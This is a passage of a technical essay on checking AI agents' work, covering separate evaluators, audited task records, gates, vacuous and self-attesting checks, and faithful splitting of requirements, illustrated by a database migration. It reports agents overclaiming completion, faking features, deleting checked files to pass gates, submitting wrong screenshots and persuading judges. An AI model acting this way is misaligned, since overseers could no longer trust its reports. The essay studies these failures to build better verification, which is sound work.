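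The sample entry is also compound. Its steps check that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows the welcome state and that the conversation appears in the sidebar, but a single flag covers all three. If the sidebar doesn't update, a careful agent leaves the flag at `false`, and the agent in the next session can't tell from the flag which check failed. A careless agent sets the flag to `true` after seeing only that a new conversation opened.

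### A separate evaluator

In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic gave the testing to a second agent, the evaluator. Before each stage of the work, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two agents negotiated until they agreed on what "done" meant. For a game maker's level editor alone, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then tested the work by clicking through the running application. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum.

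The author compared this harness with a single agent, both running Claude Opus 4.5, on a request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The harness produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is only one pair of runs, and the harness also had a planner that wrote a much longer specification, so the contracts may explain only part of the improvement.

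In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. Its grading seemed reasonable only after the author had read its logs and rewritten its prompt several times, and it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Partial work can therefore pass even with agreed clauses and a separate evaluator, if the evaluator may excuse a failure. A program that fails the stage whenever the evaluator records an unmet clause would remove some of that discretion, though the evaluator could still decline to record one.

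With Opus 4.6, the author dropped the stages and had the evaluator inspect the work at the end of the build. In one run, which built a music production program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The specification called for interactive features, but the builder had supplied only the visible part of them.

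Anthropic concluded that the evaluator is worth using when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Some premature stopping has gone away with newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its context limit, and that Opus 4.5 largely did not. But OverclaimBench found many false claims of completion from later models, so a team should test the model on its own tasks before dropping the evaluator.

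### A record that the worker can't update

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide the work among three roles:

1. A manager keeps a record of the task's requirements, all of which start as pending. It writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits on what the worker may change.
2. An executor carries out the contract in a fresh context and reports what it did.
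3. An auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the result with tools that can't alter it. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning or the transcript.
4. The manager updates the record from the audit and either writes the next contract or stops.

The auditor can use the executor's report to decide where to look, but only a clean audit can change a requirement to completed. If the harness detects that the auditor has altered the work, the audit doesn't count as evidence of completion. The manager has no access to the files or the screen, so it can't be influenced by how the work looks. It may declare the task done only when the audited record satisfies the original request.

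The manager can also stop when nothing it is allowed to do would help, or when it needs information or permission from the user. An agent that can't write a rollback can then report one of these reasons instead of success. The run also ends after 25 rounds, so a stopped run may be unfinished.

### Six conditions for one build

One test task is to compile the database program SQLite with gcov, a tool that records which lines of code run, and to make it available from the command line. LongHorizon-Harness turned the task into a contract with six conditions and audited some of them in each round. In an ordinary harness, the same model did much of the job but missed a condition required for acceptance, so it received no credit. The right-hand column gives hypothetical builds that would each break one condition.

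| Condition | How a build could miss it |
|---|---|
| Source provenance | The agent downloads another copy of SQLite instead of using the supplied source. |
| Build location | The program is in a temporary folder. |
| Instrumentation | SQLite works normally but records no coverage. |
| PATH visibility | The program exists, but its folder isn't on the list that the command line searches. |
| Executability | The command line finds the file but can't run it. |
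| Preservation of the supplied archive | The agent deletes the archive after unpacking it. |

A test that opened SQLite by its full file path would pass a build that had no instrumentation and wasn't on the PATH. The auditor instead checked the program, the PATH entry, the gcov symbols in the program and the coverage files. The last condition forbids a change, so a later step can break it even if it passes an audit in an early round.

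### What the harness gained

Ma and colleagues tested the harness on three benchmarks. The baseline for WeaveBench and Terminal-Bench was the same model running in Claude Code, which the new harness also used for its executor.

| Benchmark and model | Baseline | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
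| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row, 20.0% and 34.3%. A task passes on WeaveBench if a model judge scores it at least 0.8 out of 1, so a pass can include partial work. OSWorld counts only full scores, but its baseline could use only the screen, while the new harness also had the command line. The last row is also a small sample. The harness completed eight tasks that the baseline failed and failed three that the baseline completed, a difference that could easily be chance.

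No experiment removes only the contract. The harness also changes who plans, who judges, how much history the executor sees and how many attempts it gets, so the results show only that the combination works. Extra computation may explain some of the gain, since Qwen used 2.3 times as many tokens with the harness on WeaveBench. But it can't explain all of it, because the harness did better than the baseline on Terminal-Bench with 24% fewer tokens. The auditor accounted for 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark.

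Success rates fell in some Terminal-Bench categories, including data science, from 79% to 67% (24 attempts), and mathematics, from 92% to 75% (12 attempts). Ma and colleagues attribute some of the losses to hidden scoring rules that the manager couldn't infer from the information it had. If the manager misread the task, the auditor could check a wrong answer against a wrong contract and confirm it.

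### Checks that an empty result can pass

Bhardwaj and colleagues want the decision to stop to rest on something a third party can check afterwards. Their bounded loop has a worker, a limit on attempts, and a gate that accepts or rejects the work and that the worker can't write to. Several loops can form a graph, where no step counts as done without a gate's verdict in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The worker's own claim to have finished doesn't count. The proof shows that every step has a verdict, but they note that this doesn't make the verdict right.

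In a graph, a failure in one step can also reopen an earlier step that had passed. For example, if the rollback check fails because the forward step deleted the data, the agent has to rewrite the forward step. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that such repairs need a single limit for the whole task. With separate limits for each step, two steps could keep reopening each other forever. If three steps may take four attempts each, the agent makes at most 12 attempts without repairs and 36 with two.

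The gates are the weak point. Many requirements call for something to exist, such as a reverse step that restores the tables. A check can find that object and test whether it meets a condition, but a check that only rules out bad cases also passes when the object is missing. In the worst case, a worker deletes the file being checked and passes on its first attempt.

The remedy is to add an existence obligation, which requires that the collection is not empty, and a substance obligation, which requires that each item in it has content. Each obligation rules out one cheap way to pass:

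| Rollback check | A poor migration that still passes |
|---|---|
| No reverse step causes an error. | It has no reverse step. |
| The same, and at least one reverse step exists. | Its reverse step is empty. |
| The same, and each reverse step contains a command. | Its reverse step recreates the old table without any customers. |

The two obligations are easy to add and would catch the migration in the running example, but they don't replace the test that compares the restored tables with a copy. Ma and colleagues describe a case that would have met both. The task required a screenshot of one view of a workflow tool, and the agent saved a picture of a different view under the right file name. The file existed and had content, so only an auditor that looked at the picture could reject it.

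Vacuous checks can be hard to spot by reading them. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' own gates was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the same reference list that it used to validate what it found. A fabricated case that cited an unknown series of law reports didn't match the pattern, so the gate never examined it and passed the document. In 57 loops from their published catalogue, they found 47 faulty gates, all in code that had passed review. (The abstract gives the number of loops as 69.)

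They found these gates by mutation testing, damaging good work on purpose. The repaired gates rejected all 209 damaged versions, but those versions had guided the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates again, the gates accepted 23.3% of the new versions. A team that fixes its rollback check until it catches every planted fault should therefore hold some faults back during the repairs and use them to estimate how often the check misses a fault.

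### Values that the agent supplies

A strict check on existing work can still depend on the agent's word. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term self-attestation for a check that applies an exact criterion to a value supplied by the party being judged. They found three cases in their own system. In one, the record of which gate had run was based on what the gate itself reported.

The migration's rollback check could have the same fault if the agent's script makes the copy of the original tables. If the script makes it after the forward step has dropped a customer, the comparison passes even though the customer is still missing. An existence obligation doesn't help, because everything the check looks for is present. The team's own program should make the copy before the agent starts and keep it where the agent can't write.

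Auditing agents that hadn't written the code found the three cases of self-attestation. Neither of the paper's two sets of damaged versions could reveal them, because both sets alter the agent's files and the fault is in the program that reads those files.

### Adding a model judge with "and"

Every gate in the catalogue is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same work. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that most clauses that seem to need judgement can be reduced to such a program. For the rest, they allow a model judge only alongside a program, and the work passes only if both accept it.

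Under this rule, the judge can't add false accepts, however bad it is, because the pair accepts only work that the program alone would have accepted. It also can't reduce false rejects, and it may add some by rejecting good work that the program passed.

Suppose the program accepts 10% of bad work and rejects 2% of good work, and the judge accepts 20% of bad work and rejects 5% of good work. The ranges below cover every possible overlap between their mistakes.

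| Rule | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 10% | 2% |
| Program and judge must both accept | 0% to 10% | 5% to 7% |
| Either may accept | 20% to 30% | 0% to 2% |

If the program and the judge make mistakes independently, the "and" rule accepts 2% of bad work. If the judge wrongly accepts the same work as the program, the rule accepts 10%, and the judge adds only false rejects, which build up over a long list of clauses.

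Bhardwaj and colleagues add that an agent gains nothing by sending the judge a persuasive message, since the message doesn't change the program's verdict. This is true when the program rejects the work. But for a clause such as "the announcement reassures customers", the program may check only that the announcement exists and has the right dates. Only the judge then checks whether it reassures customers, so an agent that persuades the judge passes the clause.

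The subset argument also covers only one verdict on one version of the work, while an agent in a loop gets further attempts. The judge might wrongly reject a working rollback that the program passes, and the agent might then change it into a broken one that both accept. With the program alone, the loop would have stopped at the working version. A team can guard against this by having a person review any version that the program passes and the judge fails, before the agent changes it.

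### Whether splitting changes what agents do

None of these systems isolates the effect of atomic clauses. No published experiment appears to have given the same agent the same task with compound clauses and with atomic ones, then compared what it left out and what it falsely claimed. The evidence for splitting clauses comes from studies of graders and tests, and from harnesses that changed several things at once.

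The experiment would be fairly easy to run. The main difficulty is that splitting a requirement usually adds information. "Restores the original tables exactly" is clearer than "safely reversible", and an agent might do better with the clearer wording even in a single long sentence. The comparison therefore needs a version that keeps the detail and leaves out the splitting. It also has to separate the effect of reading a list from the effect of a gate that sends unfinished work back. Five versions of each task would cover this:

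| Version | Wording | Who decides that the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original compound sentence | Agent |
| 2 | One paragraph with every condition spelled out | Agent |
| 3 | The same conditions as separate clauses | Agent |
| 4 | As in version 2 | Gate that returns one verdict for the whole task |
| 5 | As in version 3 | Gate that returns a verdict for each clause |

If agents omit less in version 2 than in version 1, clearer wording helps. A further drop in omissions in version 3 would show that splitting the requirements helps the agent itself. Comparing versions 4 and 5 would show whether separate verdicts help an agent finish, provided that both gates use the same underlying checks and allow the same number of attempts.

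Researchers should measure omissions in all five versions with hidden checks, one for each condition. These must differ from the gate's checks, or versions 4 and 5 would look good only because the agent had worked until it passed them. To measure overclaims, they would compare each final report with the transcript, as in OverclaimBench. They should count omissions and overclaims separately, because one could fall while the other rises. An agent with a list of twenty clauses may complete more of them and still make more false claims, because it has twenty items to mark as done.

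The experiment would need about 290 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if agents left something out in 30% of runs with one version and 20% with the other. That assumes independent runs, so repeated attempts at a few tasks would not be enough. The tasks should also include some that agents nearly always finish, where a clause list might add overhead and false rejects without preventing any omissions.

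## When every clause holds and the requirement still fails

A harness that keeps an agent working until every clause passes can enforce only what the clauses contain. The migration team now has separate clauses for the schema, the records and the rollback, but a delivery can meet all three and still lose customers' data.

### A rollback after a day of use

Suppose the agent saves a copy of the old table before the migration, and the migration's reverse step deletes the new tables and loads the copy. On a fresh test database, the forward step produces the right tables with all 5,000 customers, and the reverse step restores the original exactly. All three checks pass, and the team deploys the migration.

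By the next evening, 40 people have signed up, 12 customers have changed their addresses and 3 have deleted their accounts. Then somebody finds a serious bug and runs the rollback.

| During the day | After the rollback | What the team wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people sign up. | All 40 are missing. | All 40 are present. |
| 12 customers change their address. | The old addresses are back. | The new addresses remain. |
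| 3 customers delete their accounts. | The 3 accounts are back. | The accounts stay deleted. |

The old table holds 5,000 customers when it should hold 5,037. The verifier was right that the reverse step restores the original tables exactly, which is why it wipes out the day's changes.

Hardly anyone would call this rollback safe, so the original wording, "safely reversible", vaguely covered the case. The team replaced it with "restores the original tables exactly", which a program can check but which leaves out part of what the team had asked for.

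The missing clause covers the whole sequence: "After the forward step and a day of ordinary use, the rollback leaves each current customer in the old table once, with current values, and restores no deleted customer." To check it, a program runs the forward step on a test database. It then adds, changes and deletes customers through the website, keeping its own list of who should remain. Finally, it runs the rollback and compares the old table with the list. The existing rollback clause also needs the words "if nobody has written to the new tables". Without them, no rollback could meet both clauses after a day of use.

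Writing the new clause also raises a question nobody had asked, which is what a rollback should do with a customer's second address. The new schema keeps addresses in a separate table, so it may allow a customer to have two, but the old table has room for only one. The team has to decide which address to keep in the old table and where to save the other, or block second addresses until it no longer needs the rollback.

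The earlier checks missed all this partly because each one started from a clean database. That made their results easy to interpret, but it also meant no check covered what happens between the forward and reverse steps.

### The clauses have to imply the requirement

If P is the parent requirement and C₁ to Cₙ are the clauses, a faithful split meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: if C₁, C₂, … and Cₙ all hold, then P holds.
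- Necessity: if P holds, then each of the clauses holds.

Even a perfect verifier will accept incomplete work if the clauses together aren't sufficient for the requirement, and will reject good work if any clause isn't necessary. The three migration clauses allow the rollback that deletes the day's sign-ups, and the third check, if run after a day of use, would reject a rollback that kept them.

A necessary condition is easy to mistake for a sufficient one. *When Verification Fails* (2026) gives the example of a breast cancer trial that accepts only Japanese women and requires, among other things, a HER2-positive tumour larger than 2 cm. Patients must have such a tumour to take part, but it is false that women with such a tumour can take part whatever their ethnic background. A team that accepts a delivery because every clause on its list passed is treating those clauses as sufficient, though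 it may have checked only that they are necessary.

### A check on how the parts combine

Some systems that split up work for agents include a separate check for this. Eureka is a system that breaks long research tasks into "obligations", each with its own acceptance condition, and breaks those into smaller ones. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, prove that an accepted result is correct if certain assumptions hold. The central one is about composition:

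(every child is correct) and (the merge check accepts) → the combined result meets the parent

The merge check looks for problems that no child's own verifier would detect, such as parts that contradict each other, don't fit together or rest on different assumptions. Wong and colleagues state that completing every child is not enough to establish the parent, and call the composition assumption "one of the easiest conditions to omit in an engineering implementation".

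The proof works upwards from the smallest obligations. If their verifiers never pass wrong work and the merge checks above them accept, then each parent is correct, and so on up to the whole task. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the checks never pass wrong work, and the theorem doesn't show how to write a merge check that meets it. A merge check that only confirmed that all the children had passed would add nothing and would let the split migration through.

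For the migration, one useful merge check would confirm that all three verdicts apply to the same version of the code, since the agent may have passed the records check on Monday and then changed the forward step on Tuesday to repair the rollback. A second merge check would look for assumptions that the three original checks share. Here, all three assume that nobody uses the database between the two steps.

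Merge checks should also look for circular support. Suppose the agent claims that deleting the old table is safe because the rollback can restore it, and that the rollback will work because it can read from the old table. Each claim would hold if the other were true, but once the table is deleted, the rollback fails. Wong and colleagues treat obligations that depend on each other in a circle as a single obligation that needs its own acceptance rule.

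Systems engineers had worked out a similar condition for physical components. In contract-based design, each component has a contract that states which inputs it must accept and which outputs it may produce. Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2019), in *Correct-by-construction*, give two main tests for splitting one contract into several. Each component must accept everything the one before it may produce, and the components together must do what the original contract requires. If a design passes both tests at every level, different suppliers can build the components separately, and the assembled system will meet the top requirement.

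Suppose a car's speed sensor may report anything from 0 to 200 km/h and its cruise control must accept anything from 0 to 180 km/h. Both suppliers can meet their contracts, and the car still has no defined behaviour at 190 km/h. Sun and colleagues note that engineers usually split requirements by hand and from experience, and that mistakes tend to stay hidden until integration and testing.

The same reasoning reveals the fault in the migration. On a fresh copy, the reverse step receives exactly what the forward step produced, but in real use the website has since changed those tables, for example by adding new customers and second addresses. The website is a third component between the two steps, and nobody had written a clause about it. The mathematics is harder to apply here because Sun and colleagues work with numbers that have known limits, and the states a live database could reach are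 much harder to list. It is still useful to ask, about any split, what each step can receive and from where.

### When splitting changes the logic

A split can also go wrong when every word of the original survives. "Not", "unless" and "or" each apply to some stretch of a sentence, called their scope, and a line break can cut the scope short. Consider this invented criterion for a clinical trial:

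"The patient must not have had chemotherapy or radiotherapy in the past six months, unless it was for skin cancer."

A careless split might produce three lines:

1. The patient has not had chemotherapy.
2. The patient has not had radiotherapy in the past six months.
3. Treatment for skin cancer is allowed.

| Patient | Original sentence | All three lines must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Had chemotherapy for leukaemia ten years ago | Eligible | Rejected by line 1 |
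| Had radiotherapy for skin cancer two months ago | Eligible | Rejected by line 2 |
| Had chemotherapy for breast cancer three months ago | Not eligible | Rejected by line 1 |

The time limit has come loose from chemotherapy, so line 1 excludes people for life. The exception has a line of its own, where it can't override the other two. The sentence can still be split, as long as each line keeps the limit and the exception:

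1. The patient has not had chemotherapy in the past six months, except for skin cancer.
2. The patient has not had radiotherapy in the past six months, except for skin cancer.

This works because "not A or B" here means "neither A nor B", so both lines have to hold. If the trial instead required patients to have had chemotherapy or radiotherapy, splitting that requirement into two lines would wrongly make both treatments necessary.

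Layout alone can make this difference. *Scaling Clinical Trial Matching Using Large Language Models* (2023) includes a prompt for extracting biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as a gene mutation, from trial criteria. The model should assume "or" if one sentence lists several biomarkers and their relationship is unclear, but "and" if they are on separate main bullet points. Reformatting such a sentence as main bullet points would therefore make the trial harder to enter.

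The same problem occurs in agent tasks. "The rollback must restore the old table or stop without changing anything" is a sensible requirement, but it becomes impossible to meet if it is split into two clauses that must both pass.

*SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) matches patients to trials by translating the trial criteria into formal logic, and it limits how criteria can be split so that their meaning is preserved. A language model first rewrites each criterion to make its "ands", "ors" and groupings explicit. The model then splits the criterion, but it must avoid any split that would change the scope of a negation, an alternative or a qualification. The system also checks for lost content and reversed meanings. If a split fails these checks, the model tries again with feedback, and if it still fails, the system keeps the larger unit.

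Three annotators reviewed how the system split 120 criteria from 14 trials. Precision was 98%, so the system rarely split a criterion it should have left whole. Recall was 92.45%, so it missed some splits it should have made. Missing a split is probably the safer mistake. A grader may accept an unsplit criterion when only half of it is met, but the criterion keeps its original meaning, whereas a bad split changes the requirement for every verifier that uses it.

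### How well models preserve the whole

SATIR starts from a written sentence and can leave it unchanged. An agent's task is often less explicit, so the splitter has to work out what success would involve. Confidence Reasoning Graphs are a method for estimating the probability that an agent succeeded. A language model breaks the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims, which should be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. A model then estimates the probability of each of the smallest claims, and a program multiplies the estimates.

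King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tested whether the splits had these properties. They sampled 300 graphs, 50 for each combination of two models and three benchmarks, and had three language models judge whether each step followed logically. They also tested restatements, in which the model replaces a general claim with one specific to the task. A restatement passes only if each version implies the other. The table shows the average share of checks that passed per graph and the range across the three judges.

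| Check | Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen-3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parts together imply the whole | SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 92–99% | 67–82% |
| The parts together imply the whole | SkillsBench (long tasks) | 85–92% | 68–79% |
| The whole implies each part | EnterpriseOps-Gym (office systems) | 65–80% | 42–64% |
| A restatement keeps the meaning | SWE-Bench Verified | 41–75% | 29–54% |
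| A restatement keeps the meaning | EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37–74% | 14–48% |

Both models were better at covering the whole than at leaving out unnecessary conditions. In an acceptance list, unnecessary conditions would cause false rejects.

Restating the requirement was harder than splitting it, and the migration went wrong because "restores the original tables exactly" replaced "safely reversible". Dividing the sentence at "and" was harmless. A team reviewing a list of clauses should therefore probably spend more time on the changed wording than on the divisions.

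These figures are averages over single steps, so a graph with several steps is less likely to be sound throughout. The judges also disagreed. On the office tasks, one accepted 37% of GPT-5.6 Sol's restatements and another accepted 74%, so the exact values deserve little weight. But all three agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol preserved the meaning better than Qwen did.

Imperfect splits were still useful for estimating confidence. When King and colleagues asked Qwen directly how likely the agent was to have succeeded on the office tasks, its confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 49 percentage points. With the graphs, the difference fell to 13 points. A confidence estimate can be useful when it is roughly right across many tasks, but an acceptance list for one migration must be complete, because a missing clause lets the same fault through every time.

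### Keep the parent sentence

The simplest safeguard is to keep the original requirement beside the clauses and link each clause to the words it came from:

| Words in the parent requirement | Clause |
|---|---|
| "to the new schema" | The new tables match the schema. |
| "all customer records" | Every old record appears once, with its values unchanged. |
| "reversible" | If nobody has written to the new tables, the rollback restores the original tables exactly. |
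| "safely" | After a day of use, the rollback keeps current customers and their current values. |

Words in the requirement with no matching clause point to a gap, while a clause that matches none of the words is either unnecessary or covers something the team wanted but forgot to write down.

A full table can still miss a case. Before the team thought of the day of use, it would have put the old rollback clause next to both "safely" and "reversible", and the table would have looked complete. So for each link, a reviewer should try to describe a delivery that passes the clauses but doesn't do what the words in the first column require, such as "It reloads yesterday's copy". A person or model that didn't write the clauses is well suited to this, since the author has probably already overlooked the case.

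Keeping the original wording also lets people correct a clause later. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes how requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed became formal properties, using a tool called FRET. One requirement called for corrective action in a "timely manner", and the formal version set a limit of 30 seconds. The tool can show that "timely" needs a number, but someone who knows the job has to choose it. If 30 seconds turns out to be too long for a person with an arm caught in a sleeve, a robot that takes 29 seconds will still pass the formal version, but a reviewer can tell from the original wording that the limit is wrong.

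The links also matter when a team merges clauses. In the robot project, requirements from different hazards sometimes described the same behaviour, so one property could replace several. *Plenty to FRET About* recommends keeping the links to every source. Otherwise, someone who later decides one hazard no longer applies may delete a property still needed for another hazard.

### The end-to-end clause

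At least one clause should cover a realistic sequence, from the state before the agent started to the result the user depends on. For the migration, that is the clause about a day of use. For a coding task, it might cover a customer placing an order, changing it and getting a refund. A standing clause that everything that worked before still works is also useful, and King and colleagues include one in their definition of success for coding tasks.

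The obvious objection is that this clause is itself compound. The migration clause covers sign-ups, changed addresses and deleted accounts, and a rollback could handle two of them and fail on the third. A result of "fail" wouldn't show which one went wrong. If splitting the requirement was worthwhile, it seems odd to add back a compound clause.

The end-to-end clause checks that the parts work together, while the atomic clauses help locate a failure. If the records clause and the end-to-end clause both fail, the copying step is the first place to look. If only the end-to-end clause fails, the fault is probably in how the steps combine or in a case that no clause covers. Once the team finds such a case, it can add an atomic clause for it. Keeping the end-to-end clause is compatible with "maximum viable atomicity", which also keeps conditions together when they mean something only as a unit.

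To reduce the usual dangers of a compound clause, the team should have a program compare every customer with the list and report each difference, so that no judge can accept two thirds of the result as the whole. If the team also adds up points for training, the compound clause works better as a gate than as another item in the sum, because most faults in the atomic clauses would make it fail too, and the agent would lose points twice for the same fault.

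An end-to-end clause can't replace the others, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the forward step swaps each customer's street and city, and the reverse step swaps them back. The round trip restores the old table exactly, but every address on the live website was wrong in between. Checking the records clause would reveal the swap.

Not every task needs a list of clauses. Wong and colleagues point out that dividing up work isn't worthwhile if the parts, the coordination and the merge check together take at least as much effort as doing the job directly, with no gain in reliability. Roughly the same is true of dividing a requirement into clauses. For a small script that renames some files, a team could skip the list and compare the folder before and after running it.

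A test of one sequence also covers only the events in that sequence. The clause about a day of use doesn't cover a customer who signs up during the rollback, or a rollback that stops halfway. A team can't test every sequence, so it should start with those that are likely and would cause damage it couldn't undo.
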